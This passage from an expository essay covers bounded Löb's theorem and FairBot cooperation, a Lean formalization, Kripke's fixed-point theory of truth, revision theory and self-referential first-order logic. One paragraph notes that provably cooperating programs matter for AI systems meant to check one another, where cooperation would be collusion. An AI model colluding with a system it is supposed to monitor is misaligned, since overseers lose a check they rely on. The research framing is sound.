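4. Together, these give a proof of p(k). For large k it has fewer than k symbols, so □k p(k) holds, and p(k) follows by assumption.
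5. Steps 2 to 4 show that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). But that is what ψ(k) states, so PA has proved ψ(k) for all large k in one general proof.
6. Inserting the numeral for a particular k into the general proof adds only about log k symbols. For large k, the resulting proof of ψ(k) fits within g(k).
7. By step 5, p(k) follows.

FairBot satisfies the theorem's assumption because if a proof of p(k) with at most k symbols exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, and PA can prove this from the source code. So two copies cooperate once k is large enough. The proof that they cooperate is a fixed general argument with a numeral inserted, and its length grows much more slowly than k. People who expect the copies to defect are imagining a proof that must follow an endless series of copies reasoning about copies.

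Critch extends the result from copies of one program to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will, provided that each gets a larger budget against opponents with longer code. The programs can differ in wording, programming language and basic budget, as long as their basic budgets are large enough.

Suppose two copies of FairBot run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, so that neither answer affects the other. Critch argues that even then, one copy could not gain by printing "defect", because no program ever defects against a FairBot that cooperates. A program that printed "defect" would be a different program, and FairBot would have found no proof that that program cooperates.

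### A gap in the proof, and a check by machine

The bounded theorem appeared in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, found a gap in the published proof. Levine had asked it to audit a list of open problems, one of which concerned this theorem. The model also proposed a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July 2026.

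Levine does not describe the gap, but mentions that the theorem requires "internal domination", which suggests where it was. Critch's 2016 version allows budgets other than k, and requires only that the budget actually outgrow what checking needs. But step 4 takes place inside PA, so PA has to prove that the budget is large enough. One computable function can outgrow another without PA being able to prove it. If this was the gap, it hardly affects FairBot, whose budget is k.

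Levine also reports that a version of the theorem, in a specially designed proof calculus, has been checked in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs step by step. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove the theorem in Lean for PA with two added constants, one for each action. They also prove that two copies of FairBot, which they call DupocBot, cooperate for all sufficiently large k. They are interested in AI systems that are supposed to check one another, where mutual cooperation would amount to collusion.

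As in the original theorem, condition D3 takes the most work to prove. Of about 159,000 lines of Lean, 96,000 show that PA can verify its own proofs with verifications of bounded length. Critch had expected this length to be proportional to the length of the original proof for real theorem provers. Duclaux and colleagues prove only that it is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length, but that is enough because the argument only requires verifying proofs that are very short compared with k. Language models wrote most of the code. This doesn't weaken the result, since Lean checks every step, but people still have to check that the ten basic definitions express the intended concepts.

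None of this establishes how large k has to be. As a rough illustration, suppose the proof to be checked has log₂ k symbols and checking it takes a budget of exactly (log₂ k)¹⁶. That budget stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10³². The real threshold may be far lower, and Levine lists finding it as an open problem. One suggested start is to run the search for two simple agents in a weak proof system and record the smallest budget at which they cooperate. For PA, nobody can run FairBot's search at a useful budget, which is why Duclaux and colleagues prove what the programs do instead of running them.

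Some of their results don't need a large budget. CupodBot is FairBot with the two actions exchanged, so it defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. The outcome of CupodBot against FairBot was an open problem. The axiom for the two constants says that one is 0 and the other is 1, but not which, so exchanging them turns any proof into another proof of the same length. A program and its exchanged version therefore always choose opposite actions against each other. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the budget.

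Löb's theorem can also lead to pointless defection. Consider a program that defects if it finds a proof of "If I cooperate, my opponent defects". Suppose there is a proof that the program defects. Then "I cooperate" is false, so the conditional is trivially true, and a few more lines prove it. The program would find this proof and defect. By the bounded theorem, for large k it therefore defects against any opponent. Critch, Dennis and Russell stated in 2022 that the program would cooperate with one that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues refute this.

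### Can a reasoner prove that its own search will fail?

FairBot cooperates because its search succeeds. A program is harder to predict when its action depends on a search that fails. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program, AntiBot, that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. So the sentence "AntiBot defects against its copy" is equivalent to "This sentence has no proof of at most k symbols", which is Parikh's sentence for n = k + 1. AntiBot's search fails, so it defects and the sentence is true, but no proof of at most k symbols can establish this.

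AntiBot searches for a proof of a true sentence. Duclaux and colleagues ask whether a system can show, within k symbols, that a given false sentence has no proof of at most k symbols.

This matters when FairBot plays against a program that cooperates with every opponent except CupodBot. The program searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent is CupodBot. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Since FairBot isn't CupodBot, the search fails and the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot must find a proof of at most k symbols that this search fails.

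PA can easily prove that FairBot is not CupodBot, but this does not show that the false sentence "FairBot is CupodBot" has no proof, because an inconsistent theory proves false sentences too. FairBot therefore has to rule out contradictions of up to about k symbols. If it found the proof it needs, adding a few lines would give a proof of Con(m) with only slightly more than k symbols, for some m only slightly smaller than k.

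Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. Friedman's lower bound allows proofs of Con(k) with fewer than k symbols, while the known upper bound is only some power of k. If a short enough proof exists, both programs may cooperate; otherwise, FairBot defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. Duclaux and colleagues study twelve main programs, which form 78 pairings, counting each program's match with its own copy. Lean has confirmed the outcome for 69 of these, and the other nine depend on questions of this kind. In their main results they assume that FairBot's search fails in such cases, and they repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption.

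Agents without budgets can avoid the difficulty by using a stronger theory. PrudentBot, which Bárász and colleagues described in 2014, has to establish when another agent's search in PA will fail, and it does so in a theory that includes the axiom that PA is consistent. An agent with a budget can use a larger budget instead. Since Con(k) has a proof whose length is at most a fixed power of k, a FairBot with a budget of that order should be able to prove that the other program's search fails, and cooperate. The open cases arise when the two agents have the same budget.

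## "This sentence is true" and evaluation in stages

Arithmetic avoids the liar's contradiction by referring to provability instead of truth. *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (Kripke, 1975) keeps a truth predicate but drops the assumption that every sentence is either true or false. Kripke's language has one truth predicate, T, which can be applied to any sentence in the language, including those that contain T.

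Kripke introduces the idea by imagining that we explain the word "true" to someone who has never heard it. We tell her that she may call a sentence true exactly when she may assert the sentence, and may deny that it is true exactly when she may deny the sentence. At first this helps only with sentences that don't contain "true". She can assert "Snow is white", so she can call it true. Suppose the *New York Daily News* printed "Snow is white" on 7 October 1971. Then she can assert "Some sentence printed in the *Daily News* that day is true", so she can call that sentence true as well. In this way she learns to apply "true" to more and more sentences that contain the word.

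### The rules of evaluation

Partway through the lesson, many sentences are still indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false. Kripke combines them with other sentences using Stephen Kleene's strong three-valued logic. The negation of an indeterminate sentence is indeterminate. The table gives the value of "A or B".

| | B true | B false | B indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | true | true |
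| **A false** | true | false | indeterminate |
| **A indeterminate** | true | indeterminate | indeterminate |

"A or B" is true if either part is true, even if the other part never gets a value. Likewise, "A and B" is false if either part is false. "Some number has property F" works like a long "or", and "every number has property F" like a long "and".

At each stage of the construction, T has an extension (the sentences that T is true of) and an antiextension (the sentences that T is false of). If a sentence is in neither, it is indeterminate whether T applies to it. At stage 0, the extension and antiextension are both empty. We get the next stage by evaluating every sentence of the language by Kleene's rules, using the current extension and antiextension. The sentences that come out true form the new extension, and those that come out false form the new antiextension.

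For example, let a be "1+1=2", let b be "a is true", and let c be "b is true or c is true".

| Stage | In the extension of T | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none of the three | true | indeterminate | indeterminate |
| 1 | a | true | true | indeterminate |
| 2 | a, b | true | true | true |
| 3 | a, b, c | true | true | true |

Although c refers to itself, it gets a value because its first half is true at stage 2. But in a weaker three-valued logic, one indeterminate part makes the whole compound indeterminate. Under those rules, c would never get a value, because its second half would need one first.

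The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", never enters the extension or the antiextension of T. At stage 0, T is indeterminate for every sentence, so the truth-teller is indeterminate and enters neither set. T is therefore still indeterminate for the truth-teller at stage 1, and the same happens at every later stage. The liar also stays out of both sets, because at each stage it is the negation of an indeterminate sentence.

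### Why the process only adds sentences, and why it stops

No sentence ever leaves the extension or the antiextension, because giving a value to an indeterminate sentence cannot change the value of any sentence that already has one. If "A or B" is true because A is true, it stays true whatever value B gets. If it is false, both parts are already false. The other rules work in the same way. The extension and antiextension are empty at stage 0, so stage 1 can only add to them. Every sentence with a value at stage 0 therefore keeps it at stage 1, which means that stage 2 can only add to stage 1, and so on.

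Some sentences become true only after all the finite stages. One example is e, "Every sentence in this sequence is true", where the sequence is a, "a is true", "'a is true' is true" and so on without end. Each stage adds one more sentence of the sequence to the extension, so e is indeterminate at every finite stage. Kripke therefore adds a stage ω after all the finite ones, containing everything they added. At stage ω, e is true, so it enters the extension at stage ω+1. In Tarski's hierarchy, stating e would take a language above all the finitely numbered ones, and Kripke complains that nobody had properly defined such languages.

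Evaluation must eventually reach a stage where it changes nothing, because a process that added a sentence at every stage would run out of sentences. Kripke calls this stage a fixed point. There, the extension of T contains exactly the sentences that are true by Kleene's rules, and the antiextension contains exactly the false ones. A and "A is true" are therefore always both true, both false or both indeterminate, so T is a truth predicate for the language that contains it.

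The stages define truth, but a computer can't carry them out in general. For the language of arithmetic, even stage 1 requires sorting all arithmetical sentences into true and false, which no program can do. But a program can carry out the whole process for a finite list of sentences like a, b and c, built from facts it can check. With n sentences on the list, at most n steps can add anything, so the program can stop after n steps.

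### Grounded sentences

Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a truth value at this fixed point, and defines its level as the first stage at which it has one. So a, b, c and e are grounded, with levels 0, 1, 2 and ω. The liar and the truth-teller are ungrounded.

A sentence's level can depend on facts that have nothing to do with its wording. Kripke takes his examples from the Watergate scandal. Suppose John Dean says "All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false", and Nixon says "Everything Dean says about Watergate is false". In Tarski's hierarchy, each of these sentences would have to be on a higher level than the other, which is impossible. But suppose Dean has also made one plainly true statement about Watergate, and all of Nixon's other statements about it are plainly false. Then the construction gives both sentences a value:

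1. At stage 1, Dean's plainly true statement is in the extension of T. This makes Nixon's sentence false, even though Dean's sentence about Nixon is still indeterminate.
2. At stage 2, Nixon's sentence is in the antiextension along with all his other statements, so Dean's sentence about Nixon is true.

Other facts can make an ordinary sentence paradoxical. Suppose Jones says "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false", and says nothing else about Watergate. Suppose Nixon says "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", and exactly half of his other statements about Watergate are true. Then each sentence is true if and only if it is false. Kripke concludes that no test of wording or meaning can separate safe sentences from paradoxical ones, and that a good theory must allow statements about truth to be risky. An agent may therefore be unable to tell whether its own sentence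 is safe by inspecting it.

### Other fixed points

The process can also start with the truth-teller in the extension. Then "The truth-teller is true" is true, so the next evaluation keeps the truth-teller in the extension. The process then reaches a different fixed point, at which the truth-teller is true. If we start with it in the antiextension instead, we reach a fixed point at which it is false. Neither choice is better. The fixed point reached by starting with nothing in the extension or antiextension is the smallest one, because any sentence with a value there has the same value at every other fixed point.

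The liar has no value at any fixed point, because if it had one, another evaluation would move it from the extension to the antiextension or vice versa. Kripke calls such sentences paradoxical. The truth-teller is ungrounded but not paradoxical, because it has a value at some fixed points.

A third kind of ungrounded sentence can have only one truth value. An example is "Either this sentence or its negation is true". If it were false, its negation would be true, so the sentence would be true. It is therefore true in some fixed points and false in none. It has exactly one solution, like the letter sentence with "consists of".

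### What the logic gives up

In Kripke's language, supposing that the liar is true still leads to a contradiction. But we can no longer conclude by reductio that it is not true, because a sentence that cannot be true may be indeterminate instead of false.

This approach has serious drawbacks. "If A, then A" amounts to "not A, or A", so it is indeterminate whenever A is. The liar's instance of schema T, "The liar is true if and only if the liar is not true", is also indeterminate. We can move freely between asserting A and asserting "A is true", but we cannot assert every instance of schema T.

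Kripke also considers supervaluation, a method that restores some classical logic. It counts a sentence as true if it is true for every way of sorting the remaining sentences into the extension or the antiextension. "The liar is true or the liar is not true" is then true, even though neither half is true and the liar itself remains indeterminate. Kripke calls the methods tools to explore and doesn't recommend one over the other.

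### Can a sentence report that it is not true?

At the fixed point, the liar is not in the extension of T, so it seems plain that the liar is not true. But we cannot truly say so, because "The liar is not true" is the liar itself, which is indeterminate. We also cannot truly say that the truth-teller is not true, because "The truth-teller is not true" is the negation of an indeterminate sentence. In general, "A is not true" is true only if A is false.

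This follows from the rule in the imaginary lesson, which lets the learner deny that a sentence is true only when she may deny the sentence itself. Kremer and Rivello's *Notes to The Revision Theory of Truth* mentions an argument by Michael Kremer that, on the fixed-point view, this rule is all there is to the concept of truth. It adds that Kripke endorsed this reading in correspondence.

In this language, one can state that a sentence A is grounded by saying "Either A or its negation is true." This statement is true when A is grounded, but indeterminate rather than false when A is ungrounded. So one can truly state that c is grounded, but not that the liar is ungrounded.

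Suppose we try to fix this with a predicate "grounded" that is true of the grounded sentences and false of all the others. Let R be the sentence "R is not both grounded and true".

- If R is indeterminate, then it is not grounded, so R is true.
- If R is true, then it is both grounded and true, so R is false.
- If R is false, then it is not true, so R is true.

Every case leads to a contradiction, so the language cannot contain such a predicate for its own sentences, whether we define it using T or add it as a new word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, "This sentence is either false or undefined", known as the strengthened liar. The general difficulty, which it calls a revenge problem, is that whatever status a theory gives the liar, a sentence about that status seems to produce a new paradox.

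We can safely add a predicate that covers only the sentences of the old language, and use it to state truly that the old liar is ungrounded. We can then repeat the construction, treating the new predicate as an ordinary one. But the larger language has its own liar, and we need a still larger language to state that this liar is ungrounded.

### Can a sentence report that it is not true yet?

A sentence is true by stage 1 if it is in the extension of T at stage 1. Arithmetic with T can define this property, but arithmetic without T cannot, because the definition would also let it define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Kripke shows something similar for Tarski's hierarchy. He defines "true sentence that doesn't contain T" as "x is true and x does not contain T", then defines the truth predicate of every finite level in the same way.

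"True by stage 1" covers slightly more, because "1+1=2 or the liar is true" contains T and is already true at stage 0. We can define it as follows:

1. Given a sentence A, move every negation inwards until it stands directly in front of a basic formula. Kleene's rules guarantee that this does not change the value of A.
2. Replace every use of T, along with any negation in front of it, with the false sentence 0=1. Call the result A*.
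3. At stage 0, no use of T is true, and neither is the negation of one. So A is true at stage 0 exactly when A* is true.
4. Since A* doesn't contain T, it is either true or false at stage 0. "A* is true" therefore has a definite value from stage 1 on, and we can use it to express "A is true by stage 1".

Now let S be the sentence "S is not true by stage 1", which we write as "S* is not true". S consists of a negated use of T, so S* is 0=1. Since 0=1 is false, S* enters the antiextension at stage 1. This makes "S* is not true" true at stage 1, so S is true and enters the extension at stage 2. This is the correct result, because S was not in the extension at stage 1.

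Repeating the method gives a similar predicate and a similar true sentence for every finite stage. These sentences resemble Parikh's "This sentence has no proof shorter than n symbols", which is true and has a longer proof. The liar leads to a contradiction because it denies that it is true at all, whereas S denies only that it is true by a certain stage, so S can become true later.

An agent that evaluated its own sentences in this way could truly report "I had not settled this sentence by step 100", where "this sentence" is the report itself. To report that a sentence will never get a value, it would need a word that it cannot define using its T.

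### The remaining metalanguage

Kripke does not claim that his language can express everything. The construction takes place in set theory, outside the language, and we can state that the liar is not true only from outside. He concludes that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us". He accepts that "grounded" and "paradoxical" belong to a metalanguage, since nobody uses these notions before thinking philosophically about truth. It is harder to accept this for "not true", which is part of everyday speech. Kripke suggests that when we say in English that the liar is not true, we are speaking a later form of English, in which speakers have already thought about the result of the process.

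He also describes a way to make the statement inside the language, by "closing off" T. He takes a fixed point and moves every sentence outside T's extension into its antiextension, so that T is false of all of them. Then "The liar is not true" is true. But that sentence is the liar, so the liar is now true while T is false of it. This is not a contradiction, because T still applies only to the sentences that were true before the change. T is therefore no longer the truth predicate of its own language, and defining that predicate once again requires a metalanguage.

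Later authors have tried to avoid this outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several attempts:

- Hartry Field changes the rules for "if ... then", which in Kleene's logic leave even "If A, then A" indeterminate for some sentences.
- Roy Cook and Philippe Schlenker allow an unlimited number of truth values, so that there is no complete list of statuses from which to build a final liar.
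- Graham Priest and other dialetheists hold that some contradictions are true. The logic LP has the same tables as Kleene's, but its third value means "both true and false".

On the dialetheist reading, we can assert that the liar is not true, but we must also assert that it is true. The logic must then prevent that contradiction from implying everything else. The encyclopedia reports no agreed solution to the paradoxes.

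### Evaluation as repeated correction

The revision theory of truth is the main rival to Kripke's approach. Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger developed it independently in 1982, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth*, and Gupta and Nuel Belnap published a fuller version in 1993. The theory starts with a guess about which sentences are true, and the guess covers every sentence, so none is indeterminate. It then takes the guess as the extension of T and evaluates all the sentences by classical logic. The sentences that come out true form the next guess, and the process repeats.

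If we first guess that the liar is not true, it becomes true at the next stage, and its value alternates forever. The truth-teller keeps whatever value we guessed at the start.

The sentences a, b and c settle on "true" whatever the first guess was. If we guess that none is true, they become true at the first, second and third revisions, just as they enter T's extension in Kripke's construction. If we guess that b is true but a and c are not, the first revision makes b untrue, because b depends on the wrong guess about a, and the second makes b true again. Rivello points out in *Revision without revision sequences* that each stage in a Kripke-style construction can count as an improvement on the earlier ones. A revision, however, can temporarily replace a right answer with a wrong one, as it does with b. Rivello proposes a theory that combines ideas from both approaches.

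| Sentence | Smallest fixed point | Other fixed points | Revision theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: "1+1=2" | true | true | true from the first revision on |
| b: "a is true" | true | true | true from the second revision on |
| c: "b is true or c is true" | true | true | true from the third revision on, or earlier |
| Liar | indeterminate | indeterminate | alternates |
| Truth-teller | indeterminate | true at some, false at others, indeterminate at the rest | keeps its first value |

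The revision process also continues past the finite steps. At step ω, a sentence that has settled on a value keeps it. The liar has not settled, so the theory needs an extra rule to give it a value before the revisions can continue.

No contradiction arises, because "A is true" holds at one step exactly when A held at the step before. The liar is therefore never both true and not true at the same step. Classical logic holds at every step, so "The liar is true or the liar is not true" is always true. But T never gets a final extension. The revisions never reach a fixed point because, by Tarski's theorem, no classical extension for T can be correct about every sentence.

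The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the theory aims to model the liar reasoning instead of blocking it. Its supporters count this as an advantage, since someone who thinks about the liar does move from "true" to "not true" and back. Whether this matters depends on what we want from a theory. The alternation describes the reasoning well, but the smallest fixed point gives a simpler answer to a speaker who needs to know which sentences she may assert.

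Gupta also showed that Tarski's result has limits, since some classical languages can refer to their own sentences and consistently contain their own truth predicates, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A language that could refer only to a, b and c would be a simple example, because schema T holds for all three if they are all true. Arithmetic is not an example, because the diagonal lemma guarantees a liar sentence.

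Revision theory has a revenge problem too. Suppose we add a predicate for "settles on true", and let V be the sentence "V does not settle on true". V doesn't contain T, so revising T's extension never changes V's value. If V is true at every step, it settles on true, so it is false. If V is false at every step, it does not settle on true, so it is true. Here too, fully describing how sentences behave under evaluation requires a richer language.

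### Does the brain spread the liar over time?

In revision theory, the liar has its two values at different steps of an abstract process. Fraser, Solé and De las Cuevas (2021), in *Why Can the Brain (and Not a Computer) Make Sense of the Liar Paradox?*, propose that something similar happens physically when a person thinks about the liar. They start from the puzzle that awareness of a contradiction would seem to require a brain to be in two states at once, since being aware that a sentence is true presumably involves a different brain state from being aware that it is not true.

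Their Strange Loop Model divides the relevant part of the brain into two modules. The state of one determines what the person is aware of, and the other draws inferences from this and feeds the results back to the first. Their example presents a liar-type derivation as a series of thoughts at times 0 to 11. At time 9 the person concludes that a certain sentence is not among the true ones, and at time 10 that it is. At time 11 the person remembers both conclusions, but the brain is never in two states at once. They also argue that people do not go around the loop forever, because attention fades with repetition and soon moves to something else.

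Fraser and colleagues report no experiment to test their proposal. They only partly specify the rule by which the awareness module changes. Their argument about attention relies on general findings about learning and on analogies with ambiguous pictures, such as the Necker cube, which people see alternately in two ways. They also concede that attaching times to truth values does not remove the paradox, which returns when one reasons about the values together with their times, as in "This sentence is not true at any time." They reply that they only want to explain how a physical system can represent a contradiction without being in a contradictory state.

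The model offers such an explanation, but it applies equally to computers. A computer that prints "The liar is true" and a second later prints "The liar is not true" isn't in two states at once either. Fraser and colleagues contrast the brain with a machine that must decide on a fixed truth value and so never halts, but a programmer can program the machine to stop after ten revisions. They also write that ordinary computers prohibit self-reference, but two copies of FairBot are ordinary programs, and each reasons about source code identical to its own.

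## A formula that calls itself while it is being evaluated

In Kripke's language a sentence refers to itself by a name, and a truth predicate does the rest. A formula can also refer to itself as a computer program calls itself, by sending whoever is evaluating it back to the beginning. Jaakkola and Kuusisto (2022), in *First-order logic with self-reference*, study a logic of this kind. It needs no truth predicate, codes or quotation, only two additions to the grammar of first-order logic:

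- If φ is a formula, then so is Lφ. The label L names φ.
- The claim symbol C_L is a formula. It refers to the formula labelled L and claims that this formula holds.

The examples below need only one label, so we can write C instead of C_L. The truth-teller is then LC ("this formula"), and the liar is L¬C ("not this formula").

### Truth as a game

Two players, Eloise and Abelard, evaluate a formula by playing a game. Eloise starts as its defender and Abelard as its attacker. The next move depends on the formula they have reached.

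| Formula reached | What happens |
|---|---|
| A or B | The defender chooses A or B |
| A and B | The attacker chooses A or B |
| Some x has property F | The defender chooses x |
| Every x has property F | The attacker chooses x |
| Not A | The players swap roles and go on to A |
| Lφ | They go on to φ |
| C | They jump back to Lφ |
| An ordinary atomic formula, such as x = y | The play ends. The defender wins if the formula is true, and the attacker wins if it is false |

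If a play never reaches an ordinary atomic formula, neither player wins. A formula is true if Eloise has a winning strategy, which is a way of choosing moves that wins whatever Abelard does. It is false if Abelard has a winning strategy, and indeterminate if neither player has one. For formulas without labels, one player always has a winning strategy, and the game gives the usual truth values.

### Finding a path

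Take three nodes joined by arrows, 1→2→3, and let node 3 be the target. The formula "x is the target, or x has a successor of which this very formula holds" looks like this in symbols:

L(Px ∨ ∃y(Rxy ∧ ∃x(x = y ∧ C)))

Px means that x is the target, and Rxy means that an arrow leads from x to y. C returns to a formula about x, so x must first stand for the new node. The second ∃x and the clause x = y give x this new value.

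Suppose that x is node 1.

1. Eloise has to defend an "or". Node 1 is not the target, so she chooses the second half.
2. She chooses node 2 as y. Abelard can now attack "an arrow leads from 1 to 2", but it is true and he would lose. He chooses the other part of the "and".
3. Eloise moves x to node 2. Abelard would lose by attacking x = y, so he chooses C.
4. The play jumps back to L, with x now standing for node 2. The same moves take x to node 3, and the play jumps back again.
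5. Eloise chooses "x is the target". This is true, so she wins.

Abelard had no better choices, so the formula is true of node 1. In general, it is true of a node exactly when the node is the target or has a path to the target. Ordinary first-order logic can't express this for all graphs, because each of its formulas can check for paths only up to some fixed length.

Now suppose node 1 is the target and the game starts at node 2. Eloise would lose by choosing "x is the target", so she moves to node 3. No arrow leaves node 3, so whichever node she chooses next, Abelard wins by attacking the false claim that an arrow leads there. The formula is therefore false of node 2.

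Adding an arrow from 3 back to 2 creates no path to the target, but it lets Eloise go from 2 to 3 and back for ever without having to defend a false statement. Neither player can force a win, so the formula is indeterminate of node 2. As in Kripke's Watergate examples, a change in the facts can change a sentence's status even though its wording stays the same.

The formula is therefore true whenever a path exists, but it is not always false when no path exists. *The power of clockings* (Kuusisto, 2022) gives a version that avoids this by deleting each node as the play leaves it. In a finite graph the nodes eventually run out, so every play ends. The deletions never block Eloise when a path exists, because a shortest path doesn't visit any node twice. Deleting nodes requires an operator that Jaakkola and Kuusisto's logic doesn't have.

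### The liar and the truth-teller

In the game for the truth-teller, LC, play goes from L to C, back to L, and so on forever. The liar, L¬C, loops in the same way, except that the players swap roles each time round. In both games, neither player ever has a choice, and neither wins. Both sentences are indeterminate, as they are at Kripke's smallest fixed point.

We can also see this by repeatedly replacing C with the formula it refers to. The path formula becomes "x is the target, or some successor of x is, or some successor of a successor is", and so on. The liar becomes an endless row of negations with nothing at the end to negate. Quine reported a similar objection to the phrase "this sentence". Endless replacement is harmless if a player can force the game to reach an ordinary atomic formula after finitely many moves.

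"The truth-teller or its negation" is also indeterminate, because Eloise can choose either half but both halves loop. The law of excluded middle therefore fails for some formulas. Negation in this logic is also unusual, because "not A" is true only if Abelard can win the game for A. Kuusisto (2019), in *On Games and Computation*, reads "not A" as "it is falsifiable that A".

On that reading, the liar means that it is falsifiable. Because it is indeterminate, it isn't falsifiable, so it seems to be false after all. Kuusisto replies that "false" here means only that the sentence is not in fact falsifiable, which is consistent with its being indeterminate. The logic has no word for "false" in this sense. Kripke's language has a similar gap, since no true sentence in it means that the liar is not true.

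### Setting a limit in advance

Jaakkola and Kuusisto call their logic static computation logic (SCL) and define a bounded version, BndSCL. In BndSCL, Abelard names a number before play starts, and Eloise names one at least as large. Her number limits how many times play may jump from C back to L. If the players reach C with no jumps left, the play ends without a winner. Every play now ends, but the liar and the truth-teller are still indeterminate, because their games always run out of jumps.

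Abelard names a number so that Eloise can't escape defeat by allowing too few jumps. In the graph 1→2→3, with node 1 as the target and node 2 as the start, he needs one jump to win. If Eloise could set the limit to zero, nobody would win and a false formula would become indeterminate.

The two versions can express the same properties of finite structures, but they can differ on infinite ones. Suppose the nodes of a graph are the integers, with arrows in both directions between neighbours. In SCL, the formula for "a path leads from any node to any other" is true of this graph. In BndSCL, the same formula means that the distance between any two nodes is at most some fixed number. It is not true of this graph, because Eloise has to fix the number of jumps before Abelard chooses the two nodes, and he can choose nodes that are too far apart.

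The bounded version can also define truth for arithmetic, which no formula of arithmetic can do, by Tarski's theorem. Jaakkola and Kuusisto construct a formula that applies to the code of any arithmetical sentence with all its quantifiers at the front. (Every arithmetical sentence is equivalent to one of these.) The players go through the quantifiers in order, with one jump for each. Eloise chooses a number for each "some", and Abelard chooses one for each "every". Only a calculation with particular numbers then remains. The formula is true of the codes of true sentences and false of the codes of false ones. The liar's contradiction does not return, because a liar sentence built from this formula would contain a label, so it would not be a sentence of arithmetic, and the formula is only meant for those.

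### The price of the extra power

Jaakkola and Kuusisto prove that if a sentence has a truth value in every structure, finite or infinite, then it is equivalent to an ordinary first-order sentence. Some fixed number of jumps is enough to settle such a sentence in every structure, so we can write out that many repetitions and drop the label. A sentence that uses self-reference to say something that first-order logic cannot express must therefore be indeterminate in some structure.

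This no longer holds if we consider only finite structures. One of their examples expresses that an ordered list has an even number of elements. Eloise starts with one pebble at each end and moves both inwards one step at a time. She wins if the pebbles become neighbours, which happens when the number is even, and loses if a single element is left between them. The sentence is either true or false of each finite list, but no first-order sentence expresses this property. In an infinite order with a first and a last element, the pebbles may never meet.

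SCL has a close relative that can carry out any computation. Kuusisto (2014), in *Some Turing-Complete Extensions of First-Order Logic*, combines jumps with operators that add new elements to a structure and change the relations between its elements. For every Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory), there is a sentence that behaves in the same way:

| Turing machine | Sentence |
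|---|---|
| stops and accepts the input | true: Eloise can win |
| stops and rejects the input | false: Abelard can win |
| runs for ever | indeterminate: neither can win |

The sentence lists the machine's instructions, each in the form "if the machine is in this state and reads this symbol, then write that symbol, move, and return to L". The jump back to L starts the next step of the computation. An instruction that stops the machine has a plainly true or plainly false formula in place of the jump.

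The correspondence also holds in the other direction. Given a sentence, a machine can look for a strategy that wins within one move, then within two, and so on. If a winning strategy exists, the machine will eventually find one, because in a finite structure each position allows only finitely many moves.

Jumps alone do not give this much power, because general computation also needs the new elements, which serve as extra memory. SCL leaves the structure as it is, so the game on a finite structure has only finitely many positions, and a program can always work out who wins, if anyone does. SCL cannot even express that a finite set without an ordering has an even number of elements.

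We can guarantee that every evaluation ends by giving up some of this power. Kuusisto's *The power of clockings* gives each label a limit on how many times it can be visited. If every limit is a polynomial in the number of elements, and formulas may change relations but not add elements, the logic expresses exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

### Can a formula state that its own evaluation does not end?

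The path formula calls itself to deal with the rest of the path, so it uses its own evaluation, but it does not describe that evaluation. It is about nodes and arrows, and no symbol in it refers to the players or the number of jumps. Even a limit written into a label only stops the play, and the formula does not describe that limit.

Suppose a sentence of this logic stated that its own evaluation doesn't end, meaning that neither player can force a win. A sentence is true only if Eloise can force a win, so this one could not be true. If its evaluation didn't end, it would be indeterminate, even though it described its evaluation correctly.

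A sentence might still report this about a different sentence. In the logic that matches Turing machines, the halting problem rules out a general method:

1. Take a machine that runs any program we give it, and the sentence that matches this machine. The sentence is indeterminate exactly when the program runs for ever.
2. Suppose that a second sentence is true exactly when the first is indeterminate. Then some machine accepts exactly the programs that run for ever.
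3. By running both machines side by side, we could find out whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can do this for all programs.

SCL can't in general express "A is indeterminate" either. If it could do so for every A, it could also express "A is not true", as "A is false or indeterminate". Jaakkola and Kuusisto point out that SCL lacks this ordinary kind of negation. They also prove that SCL has two other properties. By a theorem of Per Lindström, if SCL had this negation as well, it would have no more expressive power than first-order logic.

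Particular cases can be easier. In a finite graph, the path formula is indeterminate exactly when no path leads to the target but some path leads into a cycle, and a formula with the deletion operator can express this condition. An agent that used SCL to query a finite database could also recognise every endless evaluation by working through all the positions, though the program running the game would report this rather than the formula itself.

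Kuusisto considers a second negation, ∼, which means "is not verifiable", and evaluates it in two stages. In the first stage, the players ignore ∼, and we record the positions from which Eloise can force a win. In the second stage, ∼A counts as true if she could not force a win for A, and false otherwise. The sentence L∼C, "This sentence is not verifiable", loops in the first stage, so Eloise can't force a win, and the sentence is therefore true in the second stage.

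This does not lead to a contradiction, because the sentence denies only that it was verifiable in the first stage. It resembles the sentence "S is not true by stage 1", which became true at stage 2 of Kripke's construction. The two stages define when such a sentence is true, but they do not always give a way to find out. The second stage depends on whether Eloise could win in the first, and in a logic that can simulate every Turing machine, no program can always determine that.

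## "This sentence lasts three timesteps" and sentences produced over time

In Jaakkola and Kuusisto's logic, a formula can send the players back to its beginning, but it cannot express how many times they have returned. A sentence that describes its own production needs a language that can refer to time. Brody and Perlis take this feature from active logic, in which every inference takes time and the reasoner always knows the current time.

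### Reasoning one step at a time

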